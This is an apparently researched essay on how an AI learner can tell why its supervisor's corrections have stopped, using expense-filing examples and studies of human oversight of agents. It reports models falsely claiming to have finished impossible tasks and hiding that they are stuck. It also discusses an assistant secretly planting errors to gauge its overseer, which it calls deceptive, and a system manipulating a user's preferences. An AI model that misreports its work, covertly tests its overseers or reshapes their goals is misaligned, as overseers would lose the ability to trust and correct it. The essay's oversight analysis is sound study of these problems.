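| When the silent fault came | Fixed | What acceptance is worth |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks with a silent fault | 28 of 71 | 1.7 to 1 |
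| Right after a visible failure | 12 of 24 | 2 to 1 |
| After a visible failure and then one correct task | 1 of 11 | 1.1 to 1 |

The last two rows suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful, but that one piece of good work is enough to undo the effect. However, the last row comes from only six participants. The tasks also varied widely in difficulty, with people fixing the fault in 8% of attempts at one and 75% at another, though the difference between the two rows remained after adjusting for this. Overall, people did no better on silent faults after a visible failure (40%) than before one (39%).

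In 79% of the tasks where participants left a silent fault in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an agent that asked "Are you sure this is right?" would have learned little from the answer. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful. Most people who fixed one silent fault and missed the other said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed.

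Time was a better guide than confidence to whether people had fixed the fault. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of that time not typing when they fixed it (62% compared with 43%). The researchers think people may have been reading the code or working through unusual cases. An agent that treated pauses in typing as inattention could therefore misjudge its most careful supervisors.

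In interviews with 12 other people before the experiment, some described a loss of attention that would be a problem for a system learning from their corrections. One said that "once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless". Others relaxed because the task didn't matter much or they were in a hurry, so reduced attention isn't always a response to the quality of the work.

Complacency and strictness can occur together, because complacency makes a supervisor less likely to notice an error and strictness makes her more likely to correct the errors she notices. Suppose a supervisor notices 90% of a weak agent's errors and corrects 80% of those, so she corrects 72% of all its errors. When the agent improves, she might notice only 45% of its errors and correct 95% of those. She would then correct only about 43% of all its errors, despite being stricter. Participants in Wang and colleagues'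 study had little chance to become complacent, because they had nothing to do but watch the robot, and even the strong robot was headed for failure in a quarter of its attempts.

### Approving less and interrupting more

The largest body of evidence about supervising AI agents comes from Anthropic, which studied how people use Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can turn on full auto-approval, and they can interrupt the agent at any time. The company's February 2026 report found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the moment the agent starts and the moment it stops.)

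Anthropic attributes experienced users' higher rate of interruptions to a change in how they supervise. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. More frequent interruptions could therefore be a sign of active monitoring.

For example, suppose that 10% of turns include something the user would object to. A new user refuses half of these actions when asked for approval and interrupts the other half, so she interrupts 5% of turns. An experienced user who has turned off approval requests interrupts nine in ten of them, or 9% of turns. She interrupts nearly twice as often as the new user, but her total rate of objections, counting both refusals and interruptions, is slightly lower, at 9% of turns instead of 10%.

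Auto-approval also gives the agent less information about the user's attention. Clicking "approve" shows that she has seen a request, even if she didn't read it carefully. With auto-approval, the same action goes ahead without a click, whether or not she is watching.

Not every interruption is a correction. In 7% of cases people interrupted because they had received enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing the code. In a further 17% Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. An agent that counted all of these as errors would underrate its work.

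Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. On the most complex tasks, it asks for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It stops most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval before an action (11%). A timely question can prevent an error that the user would have had to correct, so corrections may become rarer simply because the agent asks more. Anthropic cautions that Claude may also ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

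People seem to supervise agents less on harder tasks. They appeared to be involved in 87% of the actions agents took on the simplest tasks through Anthropic's public API, but only 67% on highly complex ones. The true figures are probably lower, because a model classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. One likely reason for the gap is that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. An agent that moves on to harder tasks might therefore get less human input when it is more likely to make mistakes.

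### Who decides what

In Anthropic's June 2026 study of about 400,000 sessions, people made on average about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A user's silence about a plan may therefore be stronger evidence of approval than silence about a line of code, because a user who has left the code to the agent may not have formed any opinion of it.

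In the same study, a typical prompt from a novice led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert. Suppose each corrects the agent in one prompt out of four. The novice then makes one correction for every 20 actions and the expert one for every 48. An agent that counted corrections per action would wrongly conclude that it was doing better work for the expert, because the expert gave it longer tasks.

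Experts' sessions ended in verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, about twice as often as novices' sessions. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. So a novice's silence at the end of a session may mean that she has given up. But these data can't show whether experts correct Claude more, because a model rated people's expertise partly by whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them.

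### The user's experience and the agent's competence

The Claude Code figures show auto-approval and interruptions rising with users' experience, but they don't compare agents of different ability. The effects of experience and of better agents are hard to separate because people gained experience while Anthropic was releasing better models. The heaviest users may also have trusted the agent more from the start. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the February report had averaged about five a day.

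Experience with agents is also different from skill at the work. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The study was small, with only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but it suggests that people who interrupt more after hundreds of sessions may not have become better at finding errors.

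Participants improved within the session, fixing 28% of silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second. Between the rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had turned out. Practice may explain some of the gain, but learning what they had missed could also have helped. If so, a supervisor who never learns which errors she missed might use an agent for months without getting better at catching them.

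One piece of evidence from Anthropic helps separate the agent's competence from its users' habits. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The growth was smooth, though it should have jumped with each model release if better models alone had caused it. Anthropic suggests that experienced users were coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work, and that the product was improving.

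The longest turns then became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. New users may have changed the average, and people may have returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work, so the shorter turns don't necessarily mean that the agent got worse or that its regular users became more cautious. An agent that learns from all its users together could mistake a change in its user base for a change in users' opinion of it.

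The fall from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff looks more like a response to competence, because the agent's success rate rose at the same time, though the staff were also gaining experience. The fall doesn't contradict the rise in interruptions among the wider public, which was measured per turn rather than per session. A typical session in the June study had about four turns. At that length, interrupting 9% of turns means about one interruption every three sessions, so the higher staff figure must come from much longer sessions or a broader definition of intervention.

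The tasks changed as well. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and Anthropic estimates that the value of the average task rose by 27%. Harder tasks need more human input, which could hide an improvement in the agent. To isolate the effect of competence, a researcher could give the same people similar tasks with a weaker and a stronger agent, in random order, and plant a known number of errors in each agent's work. The share of planted errors people catch would show whether they correct the stronger agent less because it makes fewer mistakes or because they miss more of them.

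## Whether a learner can tell why corrections have stopped

Outside an experiment, a learner usually sees only the corrections it receives. When the expense supervisor goes from 36 corrections to 2, the assistant may be making fewer errors, or she may be letting small ones pass. She may be tired or trust the assistant too much to look closely. The remaining errors may be ones she can't recognize, or the company may have changed what it wants.

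A count of 2 fits all of these explanations, but they predict different things about errors the assistant knows of from another source, when the corrections dropped off, and what she still corrects.

| Explanation | Errors known from another source | When corrections drop off | What she still corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors | She catches as large a share as before | As the learner's tested accuracy rises | New or unusual cases |
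| Wider tolerance | She lets small ones pass and says they don't matter | At any level of skill, often under pressure | Costly errors |
| Fatigue or inattention | She misses obvious ones but sees them when shown | Late in the day or in busy weeks | No clear pattern |
| Trust | She misses obvious ones in work the learner usually gets right | After a run of successes, with a rebound after a visible failure | Conspicuous failures and unfamiliar work |
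| Errors she can't recognize | She misses them even when she looks carefully | As the obvious errors disappear | Obvious errors |
| A changed goal | She says the entry is now correct | For one kind of work, perhaps from a particular date | Everything else, as before |

These are predictions rather than findings, and several explanations can be true at once. The quickest way to separate them is to show her an error she missed. Suppose the assistant tells her that it mistakenly filed a conference fee under training. If she says "I should have caught that", she was tired or too trusting. "Close enough" suggests that she now tolerates larger errors, and "We file them there now" means that the goal has changed. If she studies the entry and sees nothing wrong, she probably can't recognize that kind of error.

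Timing helps distinguish fatigue from trust as the reason corrections stop. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, a visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but the effect was gone after one correct task. Trust explains this better than fatigue, because fatigue wouldn't disappear after a failure and return one task later.

### What silence is worth

Assume that the supervisor never corrects a right entry. If d is her detection rate, her silence changes the odds that an entry is right as follows:

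odds after silence = odds before × 1 / (1 − d)

In week 1 the assistant gets 60% of entries right, so the odds that an entry is right start at 1.5 to 1. Silence multiplies them by 10, to 15 to 1. In week 10 they start at 19 to 1, and silence multiplies them by only 1.7, to about 32 to 1.

| | Week 1 | Week 10 | Week 10 with week 1's attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance an entry is right before she looks | 60% | 95% | 95% |
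| Detection rate | 90% | 40% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio of silence | 10 | 1.7 | 10 |
| Chance an entry is right after silence | 94% | 97% | 99.5% |

In week 10, the assistant could expect 95% of its entries to be right even if she were on vacation. Her silence adds only about 2 percentage points to that.

An assistant that still assumed a 90% detection rate would expect one error in every 200 entries that received no comment, but there are actually about six.

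Wang and colleagues advise researchers to give less weight to a missing correction as a sign of approval when a robot is highly competent. The error rates in their study are too doubtful to support this advice, but the expense figures support it if people catch a smaller share of a competent robot's errors than of a less competent one's.

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searched for a target that was present in either 50% or 1% of cases. They missed 7% of the common targets and 30% of the rare ones. If they never raised a false alarm, they were about 14 times as likely to stay silent when a target was absent as when it was present in the first condition, and about 3 times as likely in the second. A learner's errors become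 rare as it improves, so its supervisor may catch a smaller share of them even if she is rested and wary.

Employers can pay reviewers to stay alert, but Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research in which the pay needed to do this rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. Reviewers have to put effort into checking work that is almost always correct.

### Too few errors to learn from

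To estimate the share of errors the supervisor catches, the assistant needs a source of information about errors other than the supervisor. If it counts only the errors she corrected, it will conclude that she catches all of them.

Suppose an auditor reviews every entry and tells the assistant which ones were wrong. In week 1 the assistant makes 40 errors per 100 entries, so it collects ten known errors in 25 entries. In week 10 it makes 5 errors per 100, so it needs 200 entries. An assistant that gets 99% of entries right would need 1,000, or 10,000 if the auditor reviewed only a tenth of them.

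Ten errors still give only a rough estimate. A supervisor who catches 40% of errors will catch two to six out of ten about 90% of the time. The assistant could rule out week 1's rate of 90%, but it could easily overlook a fall from 60% to 40%. It also needs separate estimates for different kinds of error. If one error in ten is a wrong client code, collecting ten of those at week 10's error rate takes 2,000 items, or 20 weeks at 100 items a week. The supervisor's habits could change several times before then.

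### Errors the supervisor can't recognize

A supervisor's detection rate can fall even when she is as careful and skilled as before. Suppose she catches every plain error and no subtle ones. In week 1 the assistant makes 36 plain errors and 4 subtle ones, so she catches 90%. By week 10 it has learned from her corrections and makes only 2 plain errors, but it still makes 3 subtle ones, so she catches 40%. The rate falls because her corrections have mostly removed the errors she can see.

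Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect the same selection in research done by AI agents. They argue that training on human approval concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They also expect agents to make mistakes that no person would make. In their example, an agent writes a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden objective) and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer who has only worked with human researchers might not think to check the file name.

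Recent experiments support part of this argument. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company worked with an agent that uses a web browser. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and ten of twelve attempts to calculate the savings from an aquarium pass. The agent usually failed to list the appetizers correctly because it hadn't scrolled down to a section whose heading was visible. Nothing on the screen was false, so to catch the error a person had to notice what was missing.

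Omissions were also the hardest errors to detect in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how people read models' step-by-step reasoning. People who trusted the model more, or agreed with its answer, detected fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and people who overlook an error have more reason to agree with the answer.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely improved, and they were more confident when they missed an error. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process was reasonable. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, some participants also checked the code without running a test that could expose the fault, and some saw evidence of the fault but misread it, so looking harder wouldn't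 have been enough for them.

People sometimes do catch a model's mistakes. In a trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations, or invented details, in 6.5% of the model's responses. The researchers report that cardiologists who oversaw the model identified its hallucinations most of the time, and that the cardiologists and the model together made fewer errors overall. Some inventions were easy to check against the patient's file, such as a heart finding that the scan report didn't mention. A wrong client code would be just as easy to spot for a supervisor who had the client list open.

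Corrections can also stop because people no longer look at the work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They point out that how often staff intervene doesn't show whether they understand the code or are just reacting to failures. They propose that an independent auditor ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it without AI help, and that work on it stop if they can't. Similarly, if an expense supervisor can't say how conference fees should be filed, their silence doesn't mean they approve of how the assistant files them.

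### Planting errors openly

However rarely the assistant now makes errors, somebody can measure the supervisor's detection rate within a week by planting ten wrong entries in the ledger. The supervisor can arrange this herself by asking a colleague to choose the entries, keep a list, and remove any she misses before the company pays them.

Airports have tested screeners with fake threats for years, because real weapons turn up so rarely in luggage. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate in baggage checks well below 1%. In threat image projection, software adds an image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, and a screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take remedial training.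 American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* passes on similar advice that companies using AI should occasionally insert errors into its output, track whether reviewers notice, and share the results anonymously.

Planted errors have to resemble real ones. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) notes that some projected images look artificial, which could make the system less effective. If a colleague files dinners under "office furniture" as a test, the supervisor will catch nearly all of them, but that is little evidence that the supervisor would notice a wrong client code.

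Planting errors also changes the detection rate it is meant to measure. Adding ten planted errors to a batch of 100 real entries raises the share of wrong entries from 5% to about 14%, and people catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. The ledger benefits because more of its real errors are caught, but the detection rate may drop once the planting stops.

The supervisor can test the assistant in the same way, by including receipts whose correct category she already knows. If it gets 95% of those right and she catches 40% of planted errors, she should make about two corrections per 100 items. If she makes two, those rates account for the number of corrections. But when she leaves a planted error uncorrected, the test doesn't show whether she overlooked it or let it pass, so somebody still has to ask her afterward.

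### Errors that come to light later

Some errors surface without a test, as when a client disputes an invoice. Bodkin and colleagues discuss a proposal for AI companies to review defects after the fact and record how much human and automated checking each one had received. They add that the results come late. For example, a supervisor who stopped reading in March may not learn what she missed until June.

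Counting only the errors that are found also overstates her detection rate. Suppose that over four weeks she corrects 8 errors and misses 12, and an audit later finds half of the ones she missed. The assistant would then calculate her detection rate as 8 of 14, or 57%, when it is really 8 of 20, or 40%. The 6 errors that both she and the audit missed are probably the subtle ones.

A problem discovered late can be hard to trace to its source. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) traced bug fixes in open-source software back to the changes that had introduced the bugs. They attributed each bug to the last edit of the faulty lines, but that edit may only have tidied the code. They had a language model check 1,168 of these links between fixes and earlier changes, and 736 passed.

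They then gave the original changes to AI reviewers without mentioning the bugs. The best reviewer, using Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before accepting the change, and 64.2% of those that people had found only afterward, in its top five comments. So a second, automated reviewer could find many missed errors within minutes instead of months. It did much worse on a large company's private code, where it more often needed information that wasn't in the change itself. The scores also leave out false alarms, and they can't include bugs that haven't been found.

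### Reporting mistakes and doubts

The assistant can add to the known errors by rechecking its own work. If it finds four wrong entries from last month and the supervisor corrected only one of them at the time, it should report what this shows about both its filing and her checking. Rechecking finds only mistakes that the assistant can recognize on a second look.

The assistant could also flag the entries it is unsure about. Suppose it flags 10 of 100 entries, and those 10 include 4 of its 5 errors. She would find twice as many errors as she does now by reading those 10, and only about 1% of the other 90 would be wrong. If the assistant flagged entries at random, she would find one error every two weeks.

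The evidence on whether models are less confident when they are more likely to be wrong is mixed at best. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a question about a writer's age. The probability they gave the true answer ranged from 25% to 61%. Yet all six, including those that were wrong most of the time, expressed similar uncertainty, between 0.98 and 1.34 bits out of a possible 1.58. A reader couldn't have identified the unreliable models from their stated uncertainty. Guessing a writer's age is an odd task, though, and a model may judge its own filing better.

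Models can also hide that they are stuck. *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level mathematics, found that that year's models almost never declined to answer and instead offered convincing but wrong proofs. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. Asking direct questions may work better than waiting for a model to admit that it is stuck. In the cardiology trial, the doctors found that the model corrected itself when they asked about a particular hallucination. The supervisor might therefore learn more by asking "Which receipt shows that this was a client dinner?" than from a confidence score.

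### Deliberate mistakes

Wang and colleagues suggest that designers consider having competent robots occasionally make deliberate, low-stakes mistakes. They hope this would spare people from giving unnecessary corrections, presumably because people would expect less of the robot. They didn't test the idea, and it is in tension with their other advice that a highly competent robot should avoid deviating from its best behavior.

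A learner might also be tempted to make deliberate mistakes to find out how closely its supervisor is checking. The expense assistant could misfile ten taxi rides, count the corrections, and have an estimate in a week. A visible mistake might even make the supervisor more careful for a while.

But the assistant would be presenting entries it knows are wrong as its honest work. The supervisor would spend time on faults the assistant invented and form a false idea of its ability, which would distort her later corrections. At a 40% detection rate, six of the ten errors would stay in the ledger unless the assistant went back and fixed them. The assistant would also have a private record of what it can get past her. A system trying to avoid oversight would need such a record, and she could not know how the assistant would use it.

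A supervisor can agree to a standing program of tests without knowing which entries are false. This preserves the element of surprise, which matters because a supervisor who expects a test may behave differently. Airport screening works this way. The employer runs the tests, the threats aren't real, and a screener who finds one is told immediately. Research that deceives people has similar safeguards. Wang and colleagues told their participants that the robot was learning when it wasn't, but a review board had approved the study and they explained the deception afterward. An assistant that tests its supervisor on its own initiative has neither approval nor a duty to explain. To find out how much she checks, it can ask her or propose that somebody plant errors with her consent.

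### When the goal really has changed

None of these tests helps much if the supervisor has stopped correcting something because her preferences have changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model of reward-based learning to people whose preferences change. It adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), so taking action a to move from situation s to s′ can be worth different amounts to the same person at different times. The learner's action can also change θ.

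In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant has to decide which request to follow. In another, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and rates it -100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them has a positive total from the third theory onward, so it chooses to make him a believer.

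An expense assistant that treats a lack of corrections as success has a similar incentive to convince its supervisor that categories hardly matter. If it succeeded, the corrections would stop and its score would rise because the assistant had actually changed her goal.

Scoring everything by her original standards would offer some protection, but the assistant would then keep chasing coffee receipts after the company raised the threshold, and it might even gain by persuading her to want them again. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of entrenchment "lock-in". They compare eight objectives for such a system and find that each either rewards influence that people may not want or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

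Their most careful proposal accepts a way of acting only if every version of the person would like it at least as much as having the system do nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. In the expense case, the supervisor would rather have an assistant than none under either the old threshold or the new one, so chasing the coffee receipts and ignoring them could both pass. The rule prevents some harm, but it doesn't determine which of the two the assistant should do.

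Because θ includes emotions as well as preferences, a supervisor who is too tired to object can look identical in this model to one who has changed her mind. Carroll and colleagues show that the same mathematics can describe welcome or unwelcome influence, depending on the situation it represents. The assistant therefore needs to know why the supervisor changed. For an expense threshold, it can check the company's current policy.

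Later work is more explicit about the harm of relying on a fixed picture of people's preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that systems tied strongly to people's past preferences become more misaligned as society changes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that someone's preferences at one moment may misrepresent her longer-term commitments, and that her satisfaction can't show whether a system respected her wishes or shaped them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw people change their idea of a correct result even within a single task, while the agent was still working.

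People can answer the same question differently without having changed their minds. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Six cases came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated case between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the case was hard. Some people seemed to have simplified how they decided, while others seemed to vary at random.

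Repeated cases could help the assistant distinguish a change in the supervisor's standards from ordinary inconsistency. Suppose she judges the same 20 receipts twice in one afternoon and again a month later. If she contradicts herself on two of them that afternoon and on two or three after a month, the assistant has no reason to think her standards have changed. If she is consistent that afternoon but a month later accepts all the coffee receipts she used to reject, her standard has probably changed, and the assistant can ask her to confirm the new one.

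## What a general correction tells a learner that a specific one does not

If the assistant asks about a coffee receipt, the expense supervisor could answer "leave that one" or "don't chase anything under $25". Both answers are clear, but the assistant gets more corrections like the second as it improves, and it has to work out which cases each one covers.

A correction can be general in two ways. It can be vague about a single step, like the prompt "have another look" on Wood's scale of tutoring help, which leaves the learner to find the error. It can also state a principle that covers many steps, like "file by purpose, not by vendor", which leaves the learner to work out where it applies.

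### Four filing rules

Suppose the assistant files a taxi to the airport under client entertainment because the trip was to see a client. The supervisor writes, "File this taxi under travel." The assistant is considering four rules:

- **Client:** anything connected with a client is client entertainment, and everything else is travel.
- **Vendor:** taxis and hotels are travel, and restaurants are client entertainment.
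- **Item:** the category depends on what the purchase itself was for, so any taxi or hotel room is travel.
- **Occasion:** the category depends on what the whole occasion was for, so a taxi to a client dinner is client entertainment.

| Receipt | Client | Vendor | Item | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi to the airport to visit a client | Entertainment | Travel | Travel | Travel |
| Taxi to a client dinner | Entertainment | Travel | Travel | Entertainment |
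| Dinner with a client | Entertainment | Entertainment | Entertainment | Entertainment |
| Dinner alone on a business trip | Travel | Entertainment | Travel | Travel |
| Hotel during a training course | Travel | Travel | Travel | Training |

The correction about the airport taxi excludes only the client rule. The other three rules all put that taxi under travel, but they differ on three of the four remaining receipts. A correction about the dinner with a client would have excluded nothing, because all four rules put it in the same category.

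"File by purpose, not by vendor" rules out the vendor rule but not the client rule, because the assistant could take "purpose" to mean whom the money was spent on. With only this correction, it might move the airport taxi back to client entertainment. The two corrections together leave the item and occasion rules, and the assistant could decide between them by asking one question about the taxi to the client dinner.

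So far the general and specific corrections have each excluded one rule. The general one excludes more when the assistant also considers rules with exceptions, such as "file by vendor, except for dinners alone on a trip". Suppose vendor and purpose give different answers for ten kinds of receipt. The assistant could file each kind either way, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules. A specific correction settles one kind and leaves 512. The general correction would leave one rule if the meaning of "purpose" were clear for all ten kinds. If it is unclear for three, 2³ = 8 rules remain, and three specific answers would settle the rest. At week 10's rate of two corrections a week, settling all ten kinds one at a time would take at least five weeks.

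This count treats all 1,024 rules as equally plausible. An assistant that prefers simple rules might guess "purpose" after two or three specific corrections, but it might also guess another simple rule that fits them.

### Too widely, too narrowly, or as a new goal

Suppose the company files all flights under travel because its insurer needs the total. An assistant that files everything by purpose will file a flight to a training course under training. The supervisor wasn't thinking about flights when she wrote the sentence, so she didn't mention the exception.

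The assistant could also apply the principle too narrowly. If she attached it to a taxi receipt, the assistant might change how it files taxi receipts and keep filing restaurant receipts by vendor. She would then have to repeat herself for each kind of receipt, which she was trying to avoid.

Or the assistant might treat the principle as a new goal. After weeks of remarks about dates and amounts, it could take a message about purpose to mean that the job has changed. It might then stop checking dates, or reopen the question of the airport taxi. Silence about dates could lead to the same mistake, but here the supervisor's message seems to justify the change.

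A principle applied too widely does more damage than a misread specific correction because it affects many entries, but the supervisor is also more likely to notice the mistake. If it affects five receipts a week and she has an independent 40% chance of catching each error, the chance that she misses all five is about 8%.

### Old corrections as test cases

The assistant can guard against these mistakes by saving every specific correction, along with the receipt and the right answer. Programmers do something similar with regression tests, which they rerun after each change to check that everything that used to work still does. When a new principle arrives, the assistant can:

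1. List several ways to read it.
2. Apply each reading to the saved receipts, and set aside any reading that gives an answer the supervisor has already rejected.
3. Follow the principle wherever the remaining readings agree, and ask where they don't.

In the example, the saved airport taxi rules out reading "purpose" as "whom it was for". The item and occasion readings both remain possible. Both put a dinner alone on a trip under travel, so the assistant can refile those dinners at once. It should ask about the taxi to the client dinner and the hotel.

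How well this works depends on how many corrections the assistant has saved. If a reading is wrong for a fraction q of cases, it has a (1 − q)ⁿ chance of passing n randomly chosen tests. Suppose all 36 corrections from week 1 were about categories. A reading that is wrong in one case out of ten would have about a 2% chance of passing all 36 tests, but one that is wrong in one case out of fifty would have about a 48% chance. The saved cases aren't a random sample, however, because they include only errors that the supervisor noticed.

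Entries that drew no comment are unreliable tests. Most are right, but some are dinners the assistant filed by vendor and the supervisor let pass. Her new principle should fix these errors, so the correct reading of it would fail those tests.

Sometimes every plausible reading of a principle conflicts with a saved correction. The assistant may have misunderstood the principle, or the supervisor may have changed her mind about the old case. Suppose the assistant misreads one principle in five, and she reverses an old decision with one principle in twenty. If both are equally likely to cause a conflict, a misreading is four times as likely to be the reason. There is still a one-in-five chance that she changed her mind, so the assistant should show her the old case and ask. It doesn't need to ask if she has named the case herself, as in "don't chase anything under $25, including coffee".

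### Robots that learn from remarks

Robotics researchers have built systems that learn from remarks like these. *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), by Shi and colleagues, describes a two-armed robot with a high-level policy that chooses the next instruction in words and a low-level policy that turns the instruction into movement. A person can overrule the high-level policy by saying what the robot should do instead, and the system later trains that policy on these spoken corrections. With no other extra supervision, the robot's success rate on three long tasks rose by 20%.

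Even when people corrected the robot as it worked, it was far from perfect and did only slightly better than with the retrained high-level policy. Shi and colleagues conclude that further improvement has to come mainly from the low-level policy. A good instruction doesn't much help a robot that can't carry it out. Likewise, the expense assistant can't file by purpose if it can't find out who was at a dinner.

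Zha and colleagues' *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (2023) describes DROC, a system that tries to extract knowledge from corrections for use in later tasks. They tested it on five tabletop tasks and looked at four kinds of knowledge: what a user prefers, which plans are feasible, common sense, and facts about the scene. DROC needed fewer corrections than every system they compared it with.

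An AI system can use these four kinds of knowledge to judge how widely a correction should apply. A user's preference should carry over to that user's other tasks, but not necessarily to other users' tasks. A fact about the scene, such as which drawer holds the scissors, applies only until somebody moves them. The expense assistant could sort corrections the same way. "I like short notes" is this supervisor's preference, while "flights always go under travel" is a company rule that should still apply under a new supervisor.

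TellOnce keeps a coding agent's rules until the user retracts them, so a new principle can't silently cancel an earlier fix. This guards against treating a principle as a new goal, but the agent still has to decide how widely to apply the principle.

### What developers write for their models

AI developers face a similar choice between listing cases and explaining principles when they describe how their models should behave. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. According to the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the document replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. Anthropic believes a model needs to understand the reasons for its guidance to use good judgment in new situations.

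Anthropic kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. It also wants Claude to put safety first when Claude's aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Current models may be mistaken or have flawed values, and a model with flawed values could misapply a principle without realizing it, so people need to be able to correct it.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that some detailed policies make up for models' limited intelligence, though "this is becoming less true over time". For example, the Spec used to advise models to show their work before answering a problem that needed calculation, but newer models learn to do this in training without the advice.

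In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that it did this because models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI also retired most of the detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to what people prefer.

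This is only analogous to fading. A tutor withdraws help from one pupil after seeing that pupil succeed, whereas OpenAI revises one document for a series of different models, and writes it mainly for people to read. Letting style follow users' preferences is also a reason to drop style rules, even if models haven't mastered them. OpenAI is also still teaching its models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company admits its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec and is testing new ways to train them. The closest match to fading is the advice about showing work, which OpenAI says models no longer need.

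A deleted rule can be as ambiguous as a missing correction. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that "love humanity" and "be curious" used to have their own sections, and argues that OpenAI was wrong to treat them as matters of style. Someone who saw only the new version couldn't tell whether OpenAI had dropped a section because models already behave that way or because OpenAI cares less about that behavior. OpenAI reduces this problem by publishing its reasons and a list of changes, just as the expense supervisor can announce that she will stop commenting on dates.

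OpenAI also decides in advance how easily each default can change. A model may adjust its tone based on hints, but OpenAI wants defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity to hold unless an explicit instruction overrides them, so that they don't "quietly drift". An expense supervisor could divide her rules the same way. The assistant might infer from her reactions how long its notes should be, but keep using the date format until she tells it to stop.

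More capable models may still need as much explicit guidance. OpenAI argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success is objective, but that it doesn't determine how to weigh one value against another. OpenAI also thinks a clear framework becomes more important as models act more independently, because their mistakes become more serious. It compares the Spec to a constitution that needs rulings on particular cases to show how its principles apply.

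OpenAI includes examples in its Model Spec of hard requests near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers. It also tests models on a separate set of scenarios, partly to check that they interpret the Spec as intended. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the October version have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The dinner with a client is a weak test of filing rules for a similar reason, since every rule gives the right answer.

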